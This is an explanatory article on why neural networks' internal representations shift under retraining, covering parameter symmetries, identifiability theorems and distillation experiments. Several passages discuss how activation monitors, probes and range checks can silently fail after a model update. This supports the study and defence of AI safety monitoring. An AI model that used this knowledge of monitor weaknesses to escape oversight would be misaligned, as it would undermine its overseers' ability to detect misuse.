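# Why neural networks' internal representations change with retraining, and what this means for verifying a fixed interface

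## What is an internal interface, and what does it mean to verify one?

A neural network computes its output in stages, and each stage passes the next a vector of numbers, the latent representation of the input at that point. Training determines what the numbers represent, without any engineer choosing it, yet other things come to depend on them, such as a second network that takes the vector as input, a safety monitor that scans it for signs of misuse, or a mathematical proof that puts bounds on it. When developers retrain the network, its outputs can stay almost the same while the vectors change, and whatever relied on the old vectors may then fail without raising an error.

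An internal interface is a point inside a learned system where one part produces a latent representation and something else reads it. Verifying the interface means checking that whatever reads the representation works correctly on it. The check can be anything from a test score to a theorem, and retraining affects these checks differently.

### Layers, weights and the vector in between

In its simplest form, a layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, adds a vector of constants, and applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix entries and the constants are the layer's weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss, a measure of error, on a batch of examples.

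Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, write a network of n layers as a chain of functions, f(x) = gₙ(…g₂(g₁(x))…). One can cut the chain after any layer. Everything before the cut is then one function g, everything after it is another function h, and

f = h∘g, which means f(x) = h(g(x)).

The vector z = g(x) is the latent representation at the cut, where g is the upstream part of the network and h is the downstream part. Moschella (2024), in *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, uses the same split and calls the two parts the encoder and decoder. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) assigns an interface to every hidden tensor, where an interface is a coordinate space whose units may be relabeled. In a large language model, z typically holds a few thousand numbers for each token, which is a word or a piece of one.

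By contrast, a programmer could specify the interface through which a pedestrian detector passes its findings to a route planner. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, list what a proper specification would fix: the vocabulary of objects, the coordinate system and units, the span of time a finding covers, the way uncertainty is expressed, the evidence behind the finding, and the treatment of unknown or ambiguous observations. A programmer can write the planner from that specification before the detector exists, and a later detector that meets the specification will be compatible with the planner.

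A learned interface has no such document. The loss usually depends only on f(x), so z affects training only through what h computes from it, and the seventeenth coordinate of z gets its use from the weights h happens to apply to it. In *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained an autoencoder several times on pictures of handwritten digits. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short vector and rebuilds the image from it, and here the vector had only two numbers. Each run laid the digits out differently on the plane, although the distances between them stayed about the same. The networks are equally good at the task, but the second half of one cannot use the vectors from the first half of another. This is partly because some changes to the weights, known as parameter symmetries, alter z but leave f exactly the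 same. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), which is about car software, had already argued that the structure inside a network trained end to end can change arbitrarily after retraining on slightly different data.

Working systems contain both kinds. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving system whose components pass learned vectors to one another. The system also produces explicit objects, attributes and road elements, which the company uses to validate the car's decisions as it drives. The balance may be shifting towards the learned kind. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the company has replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models, which it retrains and revalidates in a continuing cycle. Such replacements can move boundaries that engineers once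 specified inside a network.

### What reads z

The simplest reader is the next module, h in the formula. For h, "verified" usually means that the assembled system h∘g passed its tests with one particular g.

The reader can also be a separate model. *LatBridge* (2026) concerns systems in which several language models send each other latent states instead of text, and small trained mappings translate between them. It trains the mappings on the two sides separately, so developers can keep one side's mapping when the model on the other side changes. Such a link counts as verified when the two models, joined by those mappings, have completed a set of test tasks at a known success rate.

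Another example is a database of stored vectors. A search system computes a vector for every document once, stores it, and later compares it with the vector of each new query. One common use, according to Google's developer guide *Embeddings*, is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model consults retrieved documents before it answers. For a database, "verified" means that test queries brought back the right documents when the same model had computed both the queries and the stored vectors. Vectors from two different models can be incompatible even if they have the same length. Google's *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API* recommends 3,072 numbers as one of three output sizes for the model gemini-embedding-001. A third-party catalogue page, Optimizely's *Gemini Embedding 2*, gives 3,072 as the default for that model's successor and warns that the two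 spaces are incompatible.

A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from z. A linear probe computes a weighted sum w·z + b, converts the result to a score between 0 and 1, and classifies the property as present if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Developers fit w and b on labelled examples without changing the network. An activation monitor is a probe used in deployment to flag conditions such as a request for help with a cyberattack. It adds little computation because the network has to compute z anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) found that the best probes did about as well as a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the running cost, and its findings informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. A monitor is verified when it has separated cases with the property from cases without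 it, at a measured error rate, on labelled examples that were not used in training.

The usual summary of that separation is the AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the detector ranks three of the four harmful-harmless pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.75. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. It depends only on the order of the scores, so an update that lowered every score by the same amount would not change it, but a monitor with a fixed threshold would begin to miss cases.

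A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, makes z easier to read by rewriting it as a sum of columns from a large learned dictionary, each scaled by a strength. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an encoder computes the strengths, a = σ(W_enc z + b_enc), where σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and a decoder adds up the scaled columns to rebuild z. The dictionary has far more columns than z has coordinates, but only a small fraction are active at once; *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) works with hundreds active out of tens of thousands or more. Each column is called a "feature", and researchers hope that it stands for one recognisable thing. Verifying an SAE means checking that the sum comes close to the true z on held-out inputs, a test that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists as common practice, and that the inputs that activate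 a feature most share the property on its label. Both checks concern a single set of model weights, because researchers train SAEs with the underlying model frozen, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) notes.

Finally, a proof can use a network's internal layers to show that the network never gives an unsafe output. For each layer in turn, a verification tool can compute a set that contains every vector the layer could produce. Cheng and Yan give an example with two inputs that each lie between −1 and 1. Three units in the first layer compute ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so they lie between 0 and 3, 0 and 3, and 0 and 2. A unit in the next layer takes twice the first plus twice the second minus the third, so it cannot exceed 12. This bound is sound but loose, because no input gives the three units the values needed to reach 12, and the true maximum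 is 6. "Verified" here has its strongest sense, which is that the output lies in the safe set for every input in the stated range.

### Contracts, and what they assume

Proofs of this kind suggest a way to check a system in parts. An interface contract is a stated condition on the values at an interface, which the upstream part guarantees and the downstream part assumes. *ScenicProver* (2025) writes a contract as a pair (A, G), an assumption and a guarantee, which a run of the system satisfies if G holds whenever A does. Assume-guarantee reasoning is the method of combining contracts. Its basic statement, in the notation of *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), is a triple ⟨A, M, P⟩, meaning that component M has property P as long as its surroundings satisfy A.

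Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, illustrate compositional verification with a car that must stop at a red light. Under one contract, which covers the brakes and the vehicle, the speed reaches zero within three seconds if the incoming label is "red". Under a second, the network that looks at the camera image assigns the correct label within certain tested regions of images. If both contracts hold, the car stops for any red light whose image falls inside those regions, and this can be shown without analysing the whole system at once. The argument does not apply outside the regions, so Păsăreanu and colleagues call for a run-time guard that triggers a fail-safe action there.

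The same argument works at an inner layer. Let S be a set of possible values of z. If g(x) lies in S for every permitted input x, and h(z) is safe for every z in S, then f(x) = h(g(x)) is safe for every permitted input. If somebody later replaces g with a new version g′, they only need to check that g′(x) also lies in S for every permitted x. The verification of h, which may have been the harder part, still holds.

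Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, applied this to a network from the carmaker Audi that turns camera images into the next point to steer towards. They built S from the values that neurons in a late layer took on training images from a stretch of German motorway, for instance −0.1 to 0.6 for one neuron in their illustration. The training images do not cover every situation, so the proof holds only while z stays inside S, and a monitor has to warn when it leaves. They could prove that when the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far left, but not that it never suggests steering straight on.

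That property includes the condition "when the road bends right", which no one can write in terms of pixels. The team therefore trained a small classifier to recognise right-hand bends from the same late layer, and assumed for the basic proof that it made no mistakes. So the proof depends on a trained classifier of z as well as on the shape of S.

If a requirement concerns only the output, such as a steering angle that must never exceed some limit, the retrained g′ only has to produce vectors in S, whatever those vectors represent. But most safety requirements tie the output to the situation, so the contract needs a region of S for each situation. A retrained g′ might keep every vector inside S but put right-hand bends where left-hand bends used to be. The range check would pass and the old proof about h would still be valid, but the car would steer the wrong way. For these requirements,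 one can check the parts separately only if each region of S still represents the same situation after retraining.

*Neural Interoperability Protocols* (Bagheri, 2026) builds this requirement into the definition. For each meaning s, the contract names a set of valid vectors Z_s. The producer must emit a vector in Z_s whenever the input has meaning s, and the consumer must respond correctly to every vector in Z_s. If both conditions always hold, any producer works with any consumer. Bagheri states that this condition is sufficient, that neither training nor the paper's experiments establish it, and that there may be no efficient way to test whether a vector belongs to Z_s. Zheng and colleagues reach a similar position from an engineering perspective. They argue that contracts are not enough if the interface fails to preserve the meanings they depend on, but that engineers need not verify the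 complete system again if a new component demonstrably meets the old obligations. This is a research agenda, and the hard part is showing that a component meets those obligations when the interface is a vector of several thousand unlabelled numbers.

Many interfaces have an unwritten contract. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often train a monitor once and keep it fixed while the underlying model changes. This practice assumes that z will stay the same, and Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, calls that assumption an "implicit contract".

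### Kinds of update

How far z moves depends on how the developers updated the model. Duan defines an update as a change to the weights or the arithmetic that leaves the architecture unchanged, so "layer 12" still refers to the same place. Updates that fit this definition vary widely.

The most drastic way to retrain is to start from scratch with a new seed, the number that sets the random starting weights and the order of the data. Only the task, the data and the architecture then tie the new z to the old one. Developers may also change the data, by adding new cases or correcting labels, and either start over or continue from the existing weights. In continued training, they train the existing weights further on similar data. As they do, z slowly changes for the same inputs, which is called representation drift.

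Fine-tuning also starts from the existing weights, usually with less data and a narrower aim, such as teaching a model to refuse certain requests. The low-rank adapter, or LoRA, is a popular form that takes fewer computing resources. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains only a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. At the rank of 16 that Duan used, the correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the full matrix. Developers can keep the adapter separate or merge it into W, and in exact arithmetic the model computes the same function either way.

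Quantization rounds a model's weights, and in some schemes its activations, to a coarser set of values, often 8 or 4 bits each, so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. This rounding involves no training, but QLoRA trains an adapter on top of a quantized model.

A model does not always produce exactly the same z, even when nobody has updated it. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran three language models under different batch sizes and number formats, with the weights otherwise unchanged. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, changing only the batch size moved the activations by a median of about one per cent of their length. Across all the settings, only 0.076 per cent of the probes' verdicts on prompts changed. Requiring exactly the same z is therefore too strict for most readers, and a useful contract has to allow some variation.

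Retraining g usually causes much more movement than that. The developers already have results about the old system, including test scores for h, an AUC for the monitor, labels for the SAE's features and perhaps a proof. They obtained all of these with the old g, so they need to determine which still count as evidence after g′ replaces it.

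## Why can networks that compute the same function differ inside?

Retraining can change the weights before and after an interface in ways that cancel out, so that the representation at the interface changes but the network's output stays the same. This can happen even in a network with two hidden units.

### A network with two hidden units

The old network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes

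h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = 2h₁ + h₂.

So h₁ measures how far x₁ exceeds x₂, and h₂ measures how far x₂ exceeds x₁. Suppose that after retraining the network computes

h₁′ = 3·ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₂′ = 0.5·ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y′ = h₁′/3 + 4h₂′.

For the input (3, 1), the old hidden vector is (2, 0) and the new one is (0, 1). The old output is 2×2 + 0 = 4 and the new output is 0/3 + 4×1 = 4. The outputs are equal for every other input too, because h₁′/3 always equals h₂ and 4h₂′ always equals 2h₁.

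If the old readout, 2h₁ + h₂, is applied to the new hidden vector (0, 1), it gives 1 instead of 4. For the input (1, 3), the new hidden vector is (6, 0), and the old readout gives 12 instead of 2. In general, it returns a quarter of the correct value when x₁ is larger and six times the correct value when x₂ is larger. Tests of the complete new network would not reveal this, because that network uses its new readout.

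A probe or range check built for the old network would also fail on the new one. On the old network, a probe that flags h₁ > 1 catches inputs where x₁ exceeds x₂ by more than 1. On the new network, the same probe flags inputs where x₂ exceeds x₁ by more than a third, which is nearly the opposite condition. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the old hidden values never exceed 2, but h₁′ can reach 6, so a range check would flag a network that behaves exactly as before.

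The new hidden vector is a fixed linear function of the old one, h′ = Mh, where M has the rows (0, 3) and (0.5, 0). Anyone who knows M can repair the readers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the general rule. If z becomes Az for an invertible matrix A, a probe's weights w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw, and a steering vector v, which developers add to z to change the network's behaviour, must become Av. In the example, probe weights of (1, 0) become (0, 2), while a steering vector of (1, 0) becomes (0, 0.5), so whoever repairs a vector has to know whether it is a probe or a steering vector.

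### Permuting, rescaling and mixing

The matrix M swaps the two units and rescales them, and both operations are parameter symmetries, whatever values the weights have. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, prove this for swapped units in one line. Take a network f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where σ applies the same nonlinear function to each coordinate, and let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders coordinates. Replace W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. Then

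W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x).

The first step holds because reordering the coordinates before applying σ gives the same result as reordering them afterward, and the second holds because PᵀP is the identity. A layer of n units has n! orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten units. A unit's number, as in "neuron 7", therefore has no meaning outside one particular set of weights.

Rescaling works for ReLU because ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z) for any positive a. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by a, and dividing its outgoing weights by a, therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. The example does this with a = 3 and a = 0.5. A tanh unit can't be rescaled this way, but since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the signs of its weights and constant can all be flipped. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU used in many transformers, allows units only to be reordered.

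The freedom is greatest where nothing nonlinear stands between two matrices. For any invertible matrix A,

W₂W₁x = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x,

so the vector in the middle can be W₁x or AW₁x. The matrix A can rotate the space, shear it, or stretch one direction a thousandfold. No single coordinate of such a vector means anything by itself, and neither do its length or the angles it makes with other vectors. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, put all these cases under one rule: if applying a matrix before σ has the same effect as applying some other matrix after it, the weights on either side can absorb the two.

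Are there further symmetries? Zhao and colleagues collect the known answers. For tanh networks, under conditions that mathematicians have worked out, two networks with the same function can differ only by reordered units and flipped signs. ReLU networks with one hidden layer allow only reordering and rescaling, as long as no two units switch on and off along the same line. (The two units in the example do share a line, x₁ = x₂, so this theorem does not cover them. In such a small network, though, one can check by hand that no other pair of units would give the same output.)

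Deeper ReLU networks can have what Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick call hidden symmetries in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023). If a unit never switches on, small changes to its incoming weights have no effect. If two units in neighbouring layers are never active together, small changes to the weight between them have no effect either. Neither case matters much for an interface, because the values after ReLU stay the same. A later layer can also remove distinctions that earlier layers made, so the earlier representation can change without changing the output. In experiments on randomly initialised networks, Grigsby and colleagues estimated that hidden symmetries become more likely with depth and less likely as the layers and the input widen together.

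### Which symmetries apply to transformers

Different parts of a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, have different symmetries. A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token, and each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

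Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that the hidden units of a feed-forward block can be reordered without changing the function it computes. With GELU, reordering is the only change that leaves the function exactly the same. Many recent models use a gated design called SwiGLU, which passes one linear function of the input through a nonlinearity and multiplies the result by a second linear function. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that this design also allows rescaling, because multiplying a unit's branch that skips the nonlinearity by a nonzero constant c and dividing the unit's outgoing weights by c leaves the output unchanged.

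Attention layers can differ in far more ways while computing the same function. Each attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for every token it can attend to, and the inner products of the query and keys determine how much the head takes from each token. The queries and keys affect the output only through these products, so one can multiply all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose without changing the output. The head then combines value vectors and multiplies the result by an output matrix. There is no nonlinear function between these two steps, so one can also multiply the values by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the output matrix. The order of the heads can change too, because the layer adds up their results.

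Most current language models mark the order of tokens with rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. These rotations sit between the query and key matrices, so most changes to one matrix can no longer be cancelled by a change to the other. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that the only changes that still cancel are rotating and rescaling within pairs of coordinates. For a head with 128 coordinates, that leaves 128 free numbers in place of the 16,384 entries of a general matrix. Rotary encoding does not affect the freedom between values and outputs. The paper also shows that, except for a negligible set of weights, an attention layer has no symmetries besides these and the reordering of heads.

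Rotating a transformer's residual stream can leave the function it computes unchanged. Many transformers normalise the stream with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation does not change that number, so rotating before the normalisation gives the same result as rotating after it, once the learned scale factors have been moved into the neighbouring matrices. According to *ARO* (2026), the function stays exactly the same only if the same rotation is applied to the token embeddings, every layer and the output head. Fine-tuning that leaves the token embeddings unchanged therefore cannot perform this rotation, but training from scratch does not have this constraint.

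A monitor's exposure to these changes therefore depends on which part of the network it reads. Yao and colleagues give an example from attention. The query and key matrices can change without affecting the residual stream, so a monitor reading the residual stream would not detect the change. The same change would alter every length and angle in the keys, even with rotary encoding, so the cosine between two key vectors can differ between sets of weights that compute the same function.

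Networks that compute the same function may also respond differently to more training. *Same Function, Different Gradients* shows that scaling up an attention head's queries and scaling down its keys by the same factor shrinks the query gradients and enlarges the key gradients. Gradients set the size and direction of each training step, so after an ordinary step the original and rescaled networks would generally no longer compute the same function.

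### What equal outputs determine

Because of symmetries, a network's representation can change without its function changing. Identifiability is the study of how much of the representation the function does determine. This question has a simple answer for the last layer of a large family of models.

The family contains classifiers and language models that choose among k labels or tokens with the formula

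p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. Here f(x) is the embedding, the last latent representation before the output, a vector of m numbers. Each label y has a vector g(y) of the same length, called its unembedding. The function f may be a network of any depth and design.

The theorem assumes that the model's representations are diverse enough to use every direction available. The input embeddings must together span the whole m-dimensional space, and so must the differences g(y) − g(y₀) between the unembeddings and that of some reference label y₀. The differences can span the space only if there are at least m + 1 labels. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) note in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, easily meets this requirement, since it has about 50,000 tokens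 as labels and its embeddings have at most a few thousand numbers.

If two such models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), assign the same probability to every label for every input, and the first meets the diversity condition, then f(x) = Af′(x), where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for all inputs x.

The proof is short. Dividing p(y|x) by p(y₀|x) removes the sum in the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). Equal probabilities therefore imply

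f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

We can choose m labels whose differences are linearly independent and make these differences the columns of a matrix L, with L′ the corresponding matrix for the other model. The m equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ. A must be invertible, because otherwise the vectors f(x) could not span the space.

If w·f(x) detects a property from one model's last layer, then (Aᵀw)·f′(x) gives the same number in the other model, so a refitted linear probe can do exactly as well as the old one. But the old weights may not work on the other model, and distances and angles may differ between the two because A can stretch the space.

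Most interfaces lie further back, with nonlinear layers still to come. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend the idea to them. If training always arrives at the same outputs, and the layers after the interface hardly distort distances, then the representations from two runs match up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

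ε = c·√(2L + L²)·Δ.

Here 1 + L bounds the factor by which the later layers stretch or shrink small distances, and c and Δ do not depend on the model. The square root makes the bound grow quickly. A distortion of 1 per cent gives 0.14 before the constants are included, and 10 per cent gives 0.46. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the distortion is hard to measure, although some common training techniques are known to reduce it.

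Without a condition of this kind, a hidden layer can vary much more. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied linear networks with two weight matrices, ŷ = W₂W₁x, and worked out every pair of matrices that fits the training data optimally. For a task of placing items in a hierarchy, they found weights that solved it perfectly while the items' hidden vectors, plotted on a plane, formed the outline of an elephant. They chose those weights for the demonstration, and ordinary training would be unlikely to reach them, but the task doesn't rule them out.

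A hidden layer can carry information that never reaches the output. If we add a third unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂), to the two-unit network and set its outgoing weight to zero, the output stays the same. A probe can now detect perfectly whether x₁ + x₂ is large, which was impossible in the original network because its hidden values depend only on x₁ − x₂. No map, linear or not, can turn the two-unit representation into the three-unit one. A safety monitor may well look for a property that the output does not depend on, and then equal outputs don't guarantee that the hidden layer still represents it after retraining.

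### When the outputs are only close

Two training runs almost never produce exactly equal probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that nearly equal probabilities imply nearly linear relations between the runs' embeddings under some definitions of "nearly" but not others.

The usual measure of how much a distribution p′ differs from a distribution p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each input, we sum p(y)·log(p(y)/p′(y)) over all labels y, then average the sums over inputs. KL is the natural choice because training a model with the standard cross-entropy loss on examples drawn from p amounts to lowering the KL from p to the model. Nielsen and colleagues showed that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still have embeddings that are far from linearly related.

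In two dimensions, the unembeddings in their construction are arrows from the origin, one for each label, all of length ρ and pointing in different directions. The embeddings of cat pictures cluster near the "cat" arrow, and likewise for the other labels. The other model shuffles the labels among the arrows and moves each cluster to its label's new arrow, keeping the embeddings' lengths and their angles to the arrow. "Cat" might now be next to "ship" instead of "dog". For a suitable shuffle, no linear map takes the old clusters to the new ones. As ρ grows, both models become more certain of the same label for each picture, so the KL divergence between them shrinks towards zero, while the embeddings stay fixed.

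In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when the embeddings are exactly linearly related, never rose above 0.001.

KL misses the difference because it weights each label by its probability. Suppose one model gives a picture the probabilities 0.9998 for cat, 0.00019 for dog and 0.00001 for car, and another model swaps the last two. The KL is only about 0.0005, even though the first model makes dog 19 times likelier than car and the second does the reverse. These ratios reflect how the labels are arranged around the embedding, but they barely affect the KL when both labels are this unlikely.

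Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar rearrangement when they trained image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation between them was 0.55. This supports the mechanism more than the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, which is not small. With only two dimensions, the ten clusters also have to form a ring, where their order matters a great deal. In a separate experiment on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

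A different measure of closeness, the logit distance, does give a guarantee. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) compare the two models' logits, the numbers f(x)·g(y) that go into the exponentials, after shifting them to sum to zero for each input. The logit distance is the square root of the average squared difference between these logit vectors. It counts every label equally, however improbable. For the cat picture, it is about 4.2.

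They prove that

d_rep ≤ √(2m/(k − 1)) · d_logit / σ_min,

where d_rep measures how far the two sets of embeddings are from the linear relation in the theorem, and is zero only if the relation is exact. The result has conditions. There must be more than m + 1 labels. The diversity condition must hold for every choice of reference label and m others, not just for one choice. And σ_min, the smallest singular value of any of the matrices L built from these choices, must not be tiny, because the bound divides by it. That could be a serious limitation for language models. Two tokens with almost the same unembedding make some of these matrices nearly singular, and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens probably contains such pairs. A companion bound on the mean canonical correlation avoids σ_min and depends on how much the logits vary in their least variable direction that matters.

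KL can bound the logit distance too, if neither model ever gives a label a probability below some floor τ. (A floor for just one of the models gives a weaker bound.) With the floor on both, the inequality is

d_logit² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) · KL,

and Nielsen and colleagues find it informative only when the KL is about as small as τ. With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 0.00002. If every input were like the cat picture, the inequality would limit the squared distance to about 28,000, when the true value is 17.

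They tested this in practice with distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". Some students minimised KL divergence from the teacher's outputs, and others minimised the difference between their logits and the teacher's. They used three datasets: synthetic points with seven labels, CIFAR-100 pictures with 100 classes, and artificial bird pictures with 33 classes. Each bird picture also had labelled attributes, such as crest colour, which the teacher had learned to represent in a linearly readable form. The results below are averages over five teachers with five students each, and the logit rows show students trained on squared differences.

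| Data | Student matched | Label accuracy | Attribute accuracy of a linear classifier | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | KL | 0.999 | n/a | 0.58 |
| Synthetic | logits | 0.999 | n/a | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 0.48 | n/a | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | logits | 0.49 | n/a | 0.76 |
| Birds | KL | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Birds | logits | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

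The bird students trained to match their teacher's outputs under KL divergence named the species slightly better than the teacher, which scored 0.91. But the attributes could barely be read from the students' embeddings, whereas the teacher's embeddings scored 0.92 and guessing would score 0.03. A change of coordinates can't explain this loss, because an invertible linear map would have left the attributes just as readable.

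The comparison is imperfect because, on the synthetic points and the birds, the students trained to match logits also reached a lower KL than the students trained to minimise KL. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet run the experiment on language models. They also point out that other researchers find linear similarity between models trained with cross-entropy. Their own theory does not predict this, and they suspect that something in the training process favours it.

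### Same accuracy, different function

In the two-unit example, the function is the same on every possible input, and M recovers the old hidden vector exactly. The bird students, by contrast, have similar accuracy but compute a different function, and there may be no map that recovers the old hidden vectors.

Accuracy only weakly constrains the function a network computes. Two classifiers that are each right 95 per cent of the time can disagree on up to 10 per cent of inputs, and two that agree on all the training data can still differ on other inputs. Zhao and colleagues therefore distinguish symmetries, which preserve the output on every input, from changes that preserve the output only on a particular batch of data, or preserve only the average loss over a distribution.

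The small network can show this as well. Suppose that x₁ was at least as large as x₂ in all the training data. Then h₂ was always zero in training, and a retrained network might compute

h₁″ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂″ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), y″ = 2h₁″.

The new network matches the old one on all the training data, and a map between their hidden vectors fitted on that data would have looked perfect. But on the input (1, 3), the new network gives 0, where the old one gave 2. The inputs (1, 3) and (0, 4) both produce the new hidden vector (0, 4), but the old vectors were (0, 2) and (0, 4). Any function of the new vector gives the same output for both inputs, so no repair of the old readout can work on both.

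When developers retrain a real network, they usually get a mixture of the two. Averaging weights gives some evidence of the proportions. If one averages the weights of two networks trained from different seeds, the resulting network usually performs badly. Symmetry alone can cause this. For example, averaging the weights of the old and new two-unit networks gives a network that outputs 0 for the input (3, 1), although both originals output 4. Lim and colleagues report that the averaged network often works much better if one first reorders the units of one network to match the other. They also built networks without interchangeable units by fixing some randomly chosen weights at constant values. Pairs of these networks could be averaged without matching, and on three tasks the averaged networks did better than those made from ordinary networks with matched units.

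For transformers, reordering neurons alone was often not enough. Theus and colleagues also matched attention heads and rotated the residual stream. They could then move in a straight line between the weights of independently trained models, including versions of GPT-2, with little or no rise in the loss. Much of the difference between two training runs therefore seems to be a change of coordinates. But a low loss along that line shows only that the blended networks perform well on average. The two original networks can still give different answers on particular inputs, and their hidden layers can carry different information.

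## What moves the representation during retraining?

Many different sets of weights can perform the same task, and which set a network ends up with depends on how it is trained. A new seed changes the starting weights, and new data changes which features lower the loss. When training continues, random noise keeps moving the weights after the loss has settled. Fine-tuning also moves them towards values that suit a new objective.

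### A new seed

Training is most sensitive to small changes in the weights at the start. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a small image classifier up to a chosen step, made a copy with slightly different weights, and trained both on the same batches. When they made the copy at the start, changing a single weight was enough to lead the two networks to different solutions, meaning that a blend of their final weights had a clearly higher loss than either network. Small changes had much less effect 0.5 per cent of the way through training, and from the halfway point only very large changes had any. Retraining with a new seed also changes the network at the start, and by far more than a single weight.

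Reordering the units of one copy to match the other did not improve the blends. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies had learned different functions, although a better matching method might have improved the blends. Language models trained from different seeds can also learn different functions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the models' next-token predictions became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. The smaller models never reached that last phase, and predictions for rare words and content words converged less reliably than those for common words.

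The width of a hidden layer partly determines how much the layer can vary while the network's function stays fixed. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, describe a representation by a table of inner products between the hidden vectors of every pair of test inputs. They prove that in a network with one hidden layer, the parameter symmetries they consider can alter the hidden vectors only by adding features that have no net effect on the output, duplicating features, or rescaling them. All three changes can alter the table, and a wider layer has more room for them. If the number of test inputs is at most one more than the number of input coordinates, a wide enough ReLU network can usually keep its function while its table has an almost perfect positive or negative correlation with any other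 table.

Ordinary training narrows this range. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, favours solutions with a small sum of squared weights. Theiss and colleagues show that in the solutions where this sum is smallest, the added features disappear and each remaining feature counts in proportion to its effect on the output. Under some further conditions, all of these solutions have the same table, whatever the width.

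For example, in the two-unit network from the previous section, the unit that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has an incoming weight vector of length 1.41 and an outgoing weight of 2 in the old network, and 0.71 and 4 in the new one. The product is 2.83 in both networks. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squares, which for this product is smallest when both numbers are 1.68. It would therefore bring the two versions to the same scale but leave the units in swapped positions. So weight decay can make the geometry repeatable across seeds without making the coordinates repeatable.

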